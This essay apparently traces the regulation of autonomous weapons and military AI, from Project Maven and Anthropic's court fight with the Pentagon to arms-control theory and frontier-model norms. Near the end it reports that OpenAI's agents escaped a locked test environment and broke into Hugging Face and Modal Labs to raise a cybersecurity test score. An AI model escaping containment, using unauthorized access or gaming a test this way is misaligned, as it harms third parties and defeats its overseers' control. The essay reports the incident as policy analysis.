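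A treaty could still be useful without the main military powers. It could set a clear standard for the many countries that buy weapons rather than develop them, and prevent firms in member states from supplying parts. Its supporters could also use what the CCW has drafted. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and within a week the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. If Russia or the United States rejects the expert group's text in 2028, the other states could take it to a vote in the same way. They might prefer to start sooner, since a text written to satisfy Russia and the United States may not be worth adopting.

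But states would have to decide whether to accept limits that their likely enemies had refused. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty because Russia, which borders them, had not joined it. Governments in that position may never join a treaty on autonomous weapons.

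## AI companies' limits on military use, 2018 to 2026

While diplomats in Geneva were still discussing what an autonomous weapon is, some AI engineers tried to set limits of their own. Their first large protest was at Google in 2018, over a Pentagon programme called Project Maven.

Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, set up Maven in April 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Programmers used hand-labelled footage to train software that marked likely vehicles, buildings and people on an analyst's screen. The software looked for 38 kinds of object at first, and the analyst decided what each one was and whether it mattered. It reached units in the Middle East that December, to help in the war against Islamic State.

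### Google's pledge

Google supplied Maven with machine-learning software and engineering help. Most of its staff learned of this in early 2018, and more than 3,000 of them signed a letter arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war". Managers replied that the software had no offensive purpose and that the contract was worth only about $9 million, but leaked emails showed they hoped for $250 million a year. About a dozen employees resigned. Lucy Suchman, who had criticised DARPA's plans in the 1980s, helped write an open letter from academics supporting the employees. The academics feared the military would first let software identify targets and later let it launch strikes. Work thought the protesters were ignoring the American and allied lives that the software might save.

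In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract. A week later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. Under them, Google would not build weapons, or other technology whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", but it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The wording left unclear whether the principles ruled out work like Maven, because marking a truck in a video injures nobody, but an analyst may use the mark to choose a target.

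After the protest drove Google out of Maven, the data-analysis company Palantir took over the leading role, and Amazon and Microsoft did some of the work. In 2024 Palantir won a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence on one map, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to about $1.3 billion. There is no sign that the protest changed what the software did.

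The protest may have influenced the Pentagon's own rules. In February 2020 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, adopted five principles for military AI. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had started drafting them soon after the protest. Under the principles, people remain responsible for what AI systems do, the department tries to limit unintended bias, and staff must be able to trace how a system works. Each system must also have defined uses and be tested for them, and operators must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the principles cover intelligence software as well as weapons. Esper adopted them a little over two years after Maven's software went into use.

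The companies weakened their own pledges. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. In February 2025 Google deleted its list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, less than seven years after adopting it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Google executive James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should support national security. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave military staff Google's Gemini for tasks such as research and writing documents (Arroyo 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*).

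### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold to the military but kept some limits. The main facts of its dispute with the Pentagon are uncontested, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

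The limits caused no trouble for more than a year. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, officials asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its limits. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but not these two.

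On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a strategy issued by the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend.

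Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and he gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label, which no American company had received before, and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

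### Who should decide

The government's main argument was that voters elect the president and Congress to decide how the armed forces may fight, while a supplier's executives answer to neither. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. If every supplier set its own limits, commanders would have to know the terms of each program before using it. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time when they needed an exception. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but under this arrangement a company would have ruled on a military operation while it was under way.

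The government also argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Michael wrote in March that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, the government's lawyers argued that the company might build a hidden restriction into a later version. Hegseth's 30-day target makes this worry more serious, because the Pentagon would keep installing new models. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Thayer, writing for a think tank that supports Trump's policies, made a more measured case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier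 that reserves control over lawful uses leaves the military unsure what it can rely on.

Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He objected to them on grounds of reliability. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, knew how it failed, and did not believe it could yet do this work safely. Anthropic resembled a manufacturer stating the conditions in which its product doesn't work, although a missile maker would normally warn the buyer and leave the decision to them. Anthropic would also have to make the argument again for each new model, since later ones may be reliable enough.

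His objection to mass surveillance was about rights, and a better model would make the problem worse. The government can lawfully obtain many records about Americans, such as their movements and web browsing. These records reveal little on their own, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life. Legislators wrote the existing law before anyone could do that for a whole population, so permission for "any lawful use" would include uses that Congress had never considered.

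Anthropic said the Pentagon was free to use another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The company's lawyer argued that the government can choose not to buy a model that does not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The government's argument is strongest where elected officials have made a rule. Congress has left most of the detail on autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, and the main American restraint is a Pentagon directive that the department can waive or rewrite. Allowing "any lawful use" therefore leaves the department largely to set its own limits. But a company's terms are no more democratic, and a company can drop them quickly, as Google did with its pledge.

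### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Measures challenged | Label under a defence procurement law, Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors | Label under a 2018 law on supply chain security |
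| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: declined to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Latest stage | Government's appeal open in October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation that a new contract was "very close". Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but not that it could impose these penalties.

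The appeals court in Washington gave the Pentagon's judgment more weight than Lin did. Lin had looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, while the majority asked whether the department's fear was reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority held the secretary responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

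For now the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott. The government's lawyers had already conceded that the supply chain risk label did not stop contractors from using Claude on other work, according to the law firm Wiley (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*). In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

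### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and said it shared Anthropic's two concerns. But the published contract barred its models from directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each attack, so the clause would restrict little if a weapon passed senior review. OpenAI placed more weight on practical safeguards. Its models would run only on remote servers, which rules out putting them inside a drone, and its cleared staff would stay involved. After criticism, it added a clause against deliberately using its models to spy on Americans at home. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards were "safety theater", while OpenAI said its contract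 had stronger protections than Anthropic's.

Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that the Pentagon also planned to put Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, on its classified and unclassified networks. In April 2026 Google reportedly agreed to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. The contract described mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight as unintended uses, but gave Google no veto. Hundreds of employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified work, but this time the company went ahead. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

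### NSPM-11's rules for suppliers

Trump's memorandum of 5 June, which also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, turned part of this dispute into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, and that no one can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this through contract clauses or by other means, such as running the model on computers that the supplier cannot access.

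Claude Gov already met the technical part of this rule, since Anthropic could neither alter nor shut down an installed model. The memorandum doesn't mention contractual bans on certain uses, so it is less clear whether they count as a capability to "prevent use". The rule would protect soldiers from losing a tool mid-battle, but a supplier who found a dangerous fault would need approval before changing or withdrawing the model, however urgent the fix. The delayed fix for Patriot's clock in 1991 shows how dangerous a delay can be.

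The memorandum also requires the defence secretary and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. They can do so for default, if the supplier has broken the contract, or for convenience, which requires no breach. The memorandum names no company, but the instruction covers subcontractors, which matters for Anthropic because much of its government work has gone through other companies. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

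### Software that recommends targets

Neither of Anthropic's exceptions covered the main way in which armies are known to use AI in targeting, which is decision-support software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides. Such software falls outside both the American definition of an autonomous weapon system and the draft definition in the UN talks, because it does not attack anything itself and a person makes the selection. The Pentagon's 2020 principles apply to it, and the laws of war bind the person who approves the strike, but neither sets a minimum time for checking a recommendation.

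The best-documented American use of AI targeting software was on 2 February 2024, when American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven's software had helped to find targets and that people checked every one. She said the command had also tried software that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon, but found that it did worse than people.

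The most serious allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew that about one in ten of the program's judgments was wrong, which would mean about 3,700 people marked by mistake if that rate held for the whole list. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders cannot check either account against the records. If the officers were right, people approved strikes with little judgment of their own, as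 Bode and Watts feared would happen with loitering munitions.

American commanders have since used Claude in similar work. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used it, through a partnership with Palantir, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. During the war with Iran that began on 28 February, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that AI tools were sifting large amounts of data in seconds and that people would always decide what to shoot. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The two sides therefore agreed on the use already taking place and were fighting over one that nobody has documented. Hegseth's strategy would extend the existing use through a project called Agent Network, which is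 to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

### Early limits, late dispute

Google wrote its principles six months after Maven went into use. Anthropic acted earlier, including its two prohibitions in the military's terms from the start, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used Claude to run an autonomous weapon. In autumn 2025, after agencies had been using Claude for about a year or more, Pentagon officials first demanded that Anthropic drop the prohibitions. By then, separating was disruptive for both sides. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, and Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

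The rule was in place before the disputed use, but it did not settle the dispute because it was only a term in one supplier's contract. The Pentagon could replace that supplier more easily than a navy could replace Phalanx, and it had agreements with the other eight companies within about two months of the label.

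## Why review came late, and where it did not

Anthropic's prohibitions came before the use they ruled out, but the gap between weapon and rule varies widely from case to case.

| Case | First prototype or trial | First fielding | First published ethical critique | First official rule | First binding treaty rule | Review lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | 1973 | 1980 | 1985 | 2012 | None | 32 |
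| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | 1970s | 1982 | 1985 | 2012 | None | 30 |
| Aegis | 1974 | 1983 | 1985 | 2012 | None | 29 |
| Patriot | 1975 | 1984 | 1985 | 2012 | None | 28 |
| Harpy | 1980s | Early 1990s | 1985 | 2012 (American) | None | About 20 |
| DARPA's robot vehicle | 1985 | Never | 1985 | 2012 | None | Does not apply |
| X-45A and X-47B | 2002 | Never | 2007 | 2012 | None | Does not apply |
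| American attack weapons developed since 2012 | Not public | None known | 1985 | 2012 | None | −14 so far |
| Blinding lasers | 1975 (first contracts) | Disputed | 1973 | 1995 | 1995 | Negative, or over 10 if the British ship sight counts |
| Maven's software | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | None | 2 |

The official rule for lasers concerns blinding, and the one for Maven concerns military AI in general. The 1985 critique, an article in *Byte*, was about autonomous weapons as a class, not the Phalanx or Aegis in particular. Earlier objections may exist.

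The five longest lags between weapon and review all end with the same document, the Pentagon's directive of November 2012, so they reflect a single late decision. In the case of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon, another country made that decision.

### How the definition changes the answer

Scharre and Horowitz point out that people use "autonomy" for three different things: who controls the machine while it works, how complex the machine is, and what task it performs. A landmine and a toaster both run unattended on a simple switch, but only the landmine's task is dangerous. The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on control, while the British definition of 2011 depends on complexity. The Red Cross also considers the task when it proposes to ban weapons that target people.

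Each definition gives a different first weapon, and so a different lag to the 2012 directive.

| What makes a weapon autonomous | First example | In service | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It selects and attacks targets without further human action | Phalanx | 1980 | 32 |
| It does so and nobody can intervene | Tomahawk anti-ship missile | 1982 | 30 |
| It does so using software that learned what targets look like | Ukraine's Saker Scout, by its maker's account | 2023 | −11 |
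| It understands higher-level intent | None | Not yet | Negative and growing |

The critics of 1985, the campaigners of 2012 and the UN talks were all early by the British definition of an autonomous weapon, because no such weapon exists yet, but late by the American one. Loose use of the term adds to the confusion. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* refers to daily casualties from autonomous weapons in Ukraine, which fits the evidence only if the term includes drones that follow a target a pilot has marked.

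A government whose definition covers no existing weapon has nothing in its arsenal to review. Campaigners whose definition includes the Phalanx have to ask navies to give it up or else write an exemption for it, as the Pentagon did. The American definition is more useful for judging whether review came late, because people have already died in accidents with weapons that fit it.

### Early critics without authority

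The Phalanx's 32 years divide unevenly:

1985 − 1980 = 5 years before the first critique

2012 − 1985 = 27 years between the critique and the rule

For most of that time, critics had described the problem in print, but nobody responsible for the weapons had written a rule about it. Computer scientists wrote about DARPA's vehicle while it was still a plan, and Sparrow wrote about armed robots in 2007, four years before the X-47B first flew. None of these critics could cancel a contract or sit on the committee that approved one. The Navy paid for ethical advice in 2008, but it had already ordered the X-47B and did not have to follow it.

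With Patriot, by contrast, the Army had full authority over the weapon and restricted its automatic mode in time, but no outside body could object when the Army lifted the restriction.

Critics have done better when someone with authority took up their cause. Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, and because it was a government, it could keep proposing the ban until others agreed 22 years later. Scharre's working group inside the Pentagon produced the directive in about two years. Google's employees were able to end the company's part in Maven because the company needed them.

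### Why armed forces did not write rules sooner

The threat from sea-skimming missiles explains why navies automated their guns, but not why they had no policy on doing so. The 2012 directive allowed the Phalanx without senior review, so the Navy could have followed the same rule in 1980 and still deployed it. Urgency does explain the Army's decision on Patriot in 1991 and how quickly Ukraine has put software on its drones. It has little to do with the Harpy, which Israel sold to several countries that were not at war.

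Another explanation is that autonomy arrives in steps too small for anyone to notice. This fits Patriot, the X-47B and drones that could start selecting targets after a software update. It doesn't fit the Phalanx, the Harpy or the Tomahawk missile, which could pick their own targets from the day they entered service, as their buyers knew.

Secrecy delayed the debate over laser weapons until Human Rights Watch listed the American programmes, and it hid Maven from most of Google's staff. But the older weapons were hardly secret, and DARPA published its plan for a robot vehicle.

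The most convincing explanation for the American delay is that officials reviewed one weapon at a time. A lawyer could find the Phalanx lawful, then Aegis, then the Tomahawk, while no one had the job of asking what the three had in common. Army lawyers cleared blinding lasers in the same way. Anderson and Waxman note that the substance of the 2012 directive drew on the Pentagon's long-standing understandings of weapons law and policy, so the rule needed no new ideas. It did need a group assigned to look at the whole class, and the Pentagon had none before Scharre's. This explanation does not cover Patriot, whose reviewers did ask about automation, or the many countries that are not known to review weapons at all.

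### Why campaigners and diplomats took so long

In the 2014 book *Lost Causes*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter argued that which causes advocacy groups adopt depends a lot on a few well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross, whose choices smaller groups tend to follow. These organisations consider whether a cause has identifiable victims and someone to blame, and whether it suits their existing work and their relations with other groups. Autonomous weapons were one of Carpenter's cases. ICRAC had the scholars and the arguments in 2009, but a large campaign formed only after Human Rights Watch took up the subject in 2012.

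Carpenter's account explains those three years well. The simpler idea that campaigners need victims to show is weaker, because they needed victims the public would connect with the cause. Blinding lasers had hardly any victims, so the Red Cross compared them in a 1994 pamphlet with the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. Automated defences had victims long before there was a campaign, but hardly anyone treated the Iran Air and Patriot deaths as evidence about autonomous weapons.

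Rivalry between states explains recent years better than earlier ones. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that President Trump's 2025 national security strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, and Russia has resisted limits throughout its war in Ukraine. Rivals do sometimes agree, though they have less reason to when each expects to win the race. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), co-written by the Pentagon directive's lead drafter, lists several Cold War treaties between Washington and Moscow, as well as restraint on neutron bombs without a treaty. AMC Insights (2026), from a Swedish research centre, finds that the most durable inspection systems arose when enemies stood to lose everything from hidden cheating and had no other way to detect it.

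The consensus rule of the UN talks explains less of the delay than its critics suggest. No treaty has covered the Phalanx in the 46 years since 1980, and for the first 33 there were no talks to block. The same rule did not prevent the ban on blinding lasers. A veto matters when a state is willing to use it, as the states building autonomous weapons are.

### Two tests of which weapons states will limit

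Two studies have used the history of arms control to predict which rules will succeed. Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states want a rule and whether it could work. States want one when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. A rule can work if it draws a clear line, if armies can obey it in war, if states can tell whether others are obeying, and if only a few states need to agree. They find that a treaty's legal status matters little and that fear of retaliation in kind matters much more.

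In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), the American law professor Sean Watts names six traits that affect whether states accept limits on a weapon. (He is not one of the two Wattses cited on loitering munitions.) States resist limits on weapons that are effective, that armies already use widely, and that threaten to upset the balance of power. They accept limits more readily when a weapon causes wounds that doctors cannot treat or has a bad public reputation. Novelty can make states more or less willing to accept limits.

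The table applies both tests to the ban on blinding lasers and to a rule covering all autonomous weapons as the United States defines them. The scores are rough judgements.

| Criterion | Test | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Both | For a rule: guns could do the job | Against: ships have no substitute for automatic defence |
| Horror | Scharre and Lamberth | For: permanent blindness | Mixed: many people object to machines deciding, but the wounds are ordinary |
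| Clear line | Scharre and Lamberth | For: the weapon's purpose | Against: 12 years of talks for a provisional definition |
| Armies can comply in war | Scharre and Lamberth | For: rangefinders stayed legal | Mixed: jamming cuts off operators |
| States can check | Scharre and Lamberth | Mixed: no inspections, but distinctive burns | Against: software is invisible from outside |
| Few states needed | Scharre and Lamberth | For: few had programmes | Against: at least 30 have such defences, and drones are cheap |
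| Novelty | Watts | Mixed | Mixed |
| Not yet in wide use | Watts | For | Against |
| Untreatable wounds | Watts | For | Against |
| Little effect on the balance of power | Watts | For | Against |
| Bad reputation | Watts | For | For |

Lasers score nine in favour and none against, while autonomous weapons score one in favour and seven against. Using his own test, Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, similarly thought a ban or a widely accepted specific rule unlikely in the near future, mainly because states did not yet know how effective the weapons would be.

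A rule limited to weapons that select people as targets would do better, because such weapons have more in common with blinding lasers. It would still fall short, since Boulanin and Verbruggen list robotic sentry guns that can already attack by themselves. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a drone or gun could select people.

Scharre and Lamberth consider several ways around that last problem. Inspectors could examine a weapon's software, but its owner could install a new version after they left. States could instead ban something visible, such as all small armed drones, whether or not the drones can choose targets. Such a ban would be easy to check but almost impossible to agree on now, because both sides in Ukraine depend on small drones with human pilots.

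Sauer writes in *Stepping back from the brink* that many people expect a treaty to require meaningful human control rather than ban a type of weapon. Such a requirement would not go out of date when the technology changed. But Scharre and Lamberth found that flat bans on a weapon usually hold up better in war than rules on how to use it. Limits on submarines and bombers, which allowed some uses and forbade others, broke down once militaries found them hard to follow.

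Both tests are drawn from the history they explain, so their fit with past cases proves little. Neither easily explains the ban on landmines, which were useful and widespread when most countries banned them. Watts attributes the ban to decades of patient campaigning, and concedes that politics, timing and personalities can outweigh a weapon's traits.

### The case for waiting

Casey-Maslen (2021), in *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls a ban on autonomous weapons premature because nobody yet knows whether they would kill more civilians or fewer. Early rules give this argument some support. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned gas-filled shells, and Scharre and Lamberth describe how Germany then exploited the wording by releasing gas from canisters. The same conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. By 1907 aircraft looked more promising,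 and France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal.

The five-year limit sensibly guarded against a wrong guess, but it also let states drop the ban just as the weapon became useful. The Pentagon's directive carried a similar risk until officials removed its expiry clause.

Evidence from use can also improve a rule. Early studies warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode, but only a war could show how few enemy missiles and how many friendly aircraft the crews would encounter. Rules written after a weapon has been used can also cover details. Scharre and Lamberth note that the treaties on mines and cluster munitions have complicated exceptions buried in their definitions, which drafters could write because they knew the weapons.

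However, the evidence may never arrive, as the case of the Kargu-2 in Libya suggests. People may also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster, as in the Iran Air inquiry. Trabucco, a scholar of military law, lists waiting for a first catastrophe to create political will among governments' options, but this is a poor option if investigators blame the crew.

Waiting also lets armies come to depend on the weapon. An early rule, even a flawed one, can be a starting point for later ones. The 1899 ban on gas failed badly in the First World War, when armies fired up to 66 million gas shells, according to estimates Watts cites. Yet governments banned the use of gas again in 1925 and its production in 1993, and Watts writes that only six of the twentieth century's hundreds of armed conflicts involved chemical weapons.

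Late control has occasionally worked even against an effective weapon. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns in the 1592 invasion of Korea. After Tokugawa Ieyasu unified Japan, his government moved the gunsmiths to one city, put them on salaries and ordered very few guns. Japan largely did without firearms until the nineteenth century. The shoguns controlled every gunmaker and no foreign army forced them to rearm, advantages that no government has with drones.

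At an Oxford University seminar, the researcher Neil Renic distinguished rules made before a weapon's first use, during its early use, and after wide use. In the blog post *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he argues that the best time to make rules is when people expect a battle-ready version soon. Blinding lasers fit this closely, since governments banned them in the year a Chinese company put one on sale.

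### Where early norms have held

Lasers are one of several cases in which the rule came first. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil, 2017) collects data on such agreements since 1850 and closely studies two of them, on weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. Together with the failures, these cases suggest five conditions.

1. The armed forces can do without the weapon. Armies had other means of doing what blinding lasers did, and bans on weapons on the moon and in Antarctica gave up little of military use. States dropped the balloon ban when aircraft became valuable.

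2. The rule describes a purpose or an effect that people can recognise. The laser ban covers weapons designed to blind, whatever their technology. The 1899 ban on gas covered one method of delivery and left another open.

3. The rule comes before any force depends on the weapon, but after the weapon has become real enough for governments to take seriously.

4. No single user or supplier can drop the rule alone. The Army ended its own restriction on Patriot, and Google deleted its own pledge. Sweden and the Red Cross put the laser ban into a treaty.

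5. Others would notice a breach and could answer it. A burned retina is evidence, and several powers could have built lasers of their own. An enemy cannot see a change in a drone's software.

The laser ban meets all five conditions, so we can't tell from it which were unnecessary. The Pentagon's directive has lasted 14 years without meeting the fourth, but no American programme is publicly known to have tested the directive.

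A ban on weapons that select people would meet the second condition and, for now, probably the third. It would meet the fourth only if states wrote it into a treaty. The first is uncertain, because an army under heavy jamming may decide it needs such weapons. The fifth is the hardest to meet, because investigators would need the operator's records to prove a breach.

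## When norms can shape frontier AI

The evidence on what helped early norms hold comes from weapons that governments ordered and armies used. A frontier AI model goes through similar stages, but private companies run most of those stages, and a model can go from plan to public release in months.

### From planning to copying

A developer first plans a model and secures the computing power, or compute, to train it. The two main parts of training are pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as writing code and the developer rewards good results. Training produces a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer's staff usually work with the model before customers can, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups the company's safeguards under research, internal deployment and external deployment.

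| Stage of a weapon | Stage of a frontier model | What a norm can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and contract | Planning and compute | Whether and when to start, how large the model is, how secure the site must be |
| Prototype and testing | Training | What the developer rewards, how it isolates and monitors the model, when it has to stop |
| Trials with selected units | Internal use | Who inside the company may use the model, and for what |
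| Fielding | Release | Who gets access, what the model refuses to do, when the developer withdraws it |
| Export or capture | Copying of the weights | Very little about the model itself, only other people's defences against it |

Internal use of a frontier model matters far more than military trials of a weapon. Patriot's automatic mode killed no one until it was used in a war. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A rule that applied only from release would have missed this, so the review lag for a frontier model should be measured from when the company begins using the model itself.

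A released model is easier to correct than a fielded weapon. Most frontier models run on their developer's servers, so the developer can tighten a filter for every customer at once, which no one could do with the Phalanx guns of 25 navies. The developer loses this advantage when a customer installs its own copy, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, or when the weights are published or stolen. Rivals can also reproduce some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Willison (2026) noted in a blog post that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Norms on copying therefore have to take effect before a model is copied, through security and decisions about what to publish.

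### Where the comparison fails

A government that dislikes a weapon can usually decline to buy it. Frontier AI developers spend investors' money and sell to the public, so a defence ministry's approval process gives the state no control over what they build. The state needs a law or the companies' cooperation instead, and it often learns about a dangerous capability from the company that created it.

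One model also has many uses. The laser ban covered weapons built to blind people, but the same Claude model can write a supply schedule, summarise intercepted messages or look for flaws in software. European legislators ran into this problem with the EU AI Act, because the European Commission's first draft, in 2021, sorted AI systems by intended use. Negotiators added most of the duties on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Rules for frontier AI therefore tend to apply to a capability, an amount of compute or a particular use.

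Paul Scharre's group took two years to write the Pentagon's directive. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It released the model 27 days later, on 3 September. Hegseth wants new models in military use within 30 days of release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares legislators to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the big AI companies.

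### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025 the first *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a risk may already have arrived, leaving no time to respond. Collingridge worried about technologies that slowly become too entrenched to change, while the experts were more concerned that a capability could appear suddenly. They suggested that governments could ease the dilemma by setting up early-warning systems that trigger specific measures, or by requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

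How much evidence a rule needs became a dispute in 2025. That summer twenty researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani and including Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in the journal *Science*. They wanted scientific understanding rather than hype to guide policy, and policy to produce more of that understanding. They suggested that governments could encourage companies to test models before release and disclose their safety practices, and could protect outside researchers who probe the models. An earlier version of their argument had been online since 2024.

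Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worried about the effects of waiting for evidence before regulating. They recalled that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s had called for better evidence as a way to delay regulation. Requiring strong evidence also favours action on familiar harms, which people can measure, over harms that have never happened. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted the first rules to uncover evidence, and listed 15 goals for them, including model registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

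The two groups recommend much the same rules but disagree about what should happen while the evidence is still coming in. The history of these weapons partly supports both. The Army's early studies of Patriot provided good evidence that led to a sensible restriction in time. But the Pentagon took 24 years after Iran Air 655 to write a policy on autonomy, so evidence alone does not lead to a rule if nobody has the job of writing one.

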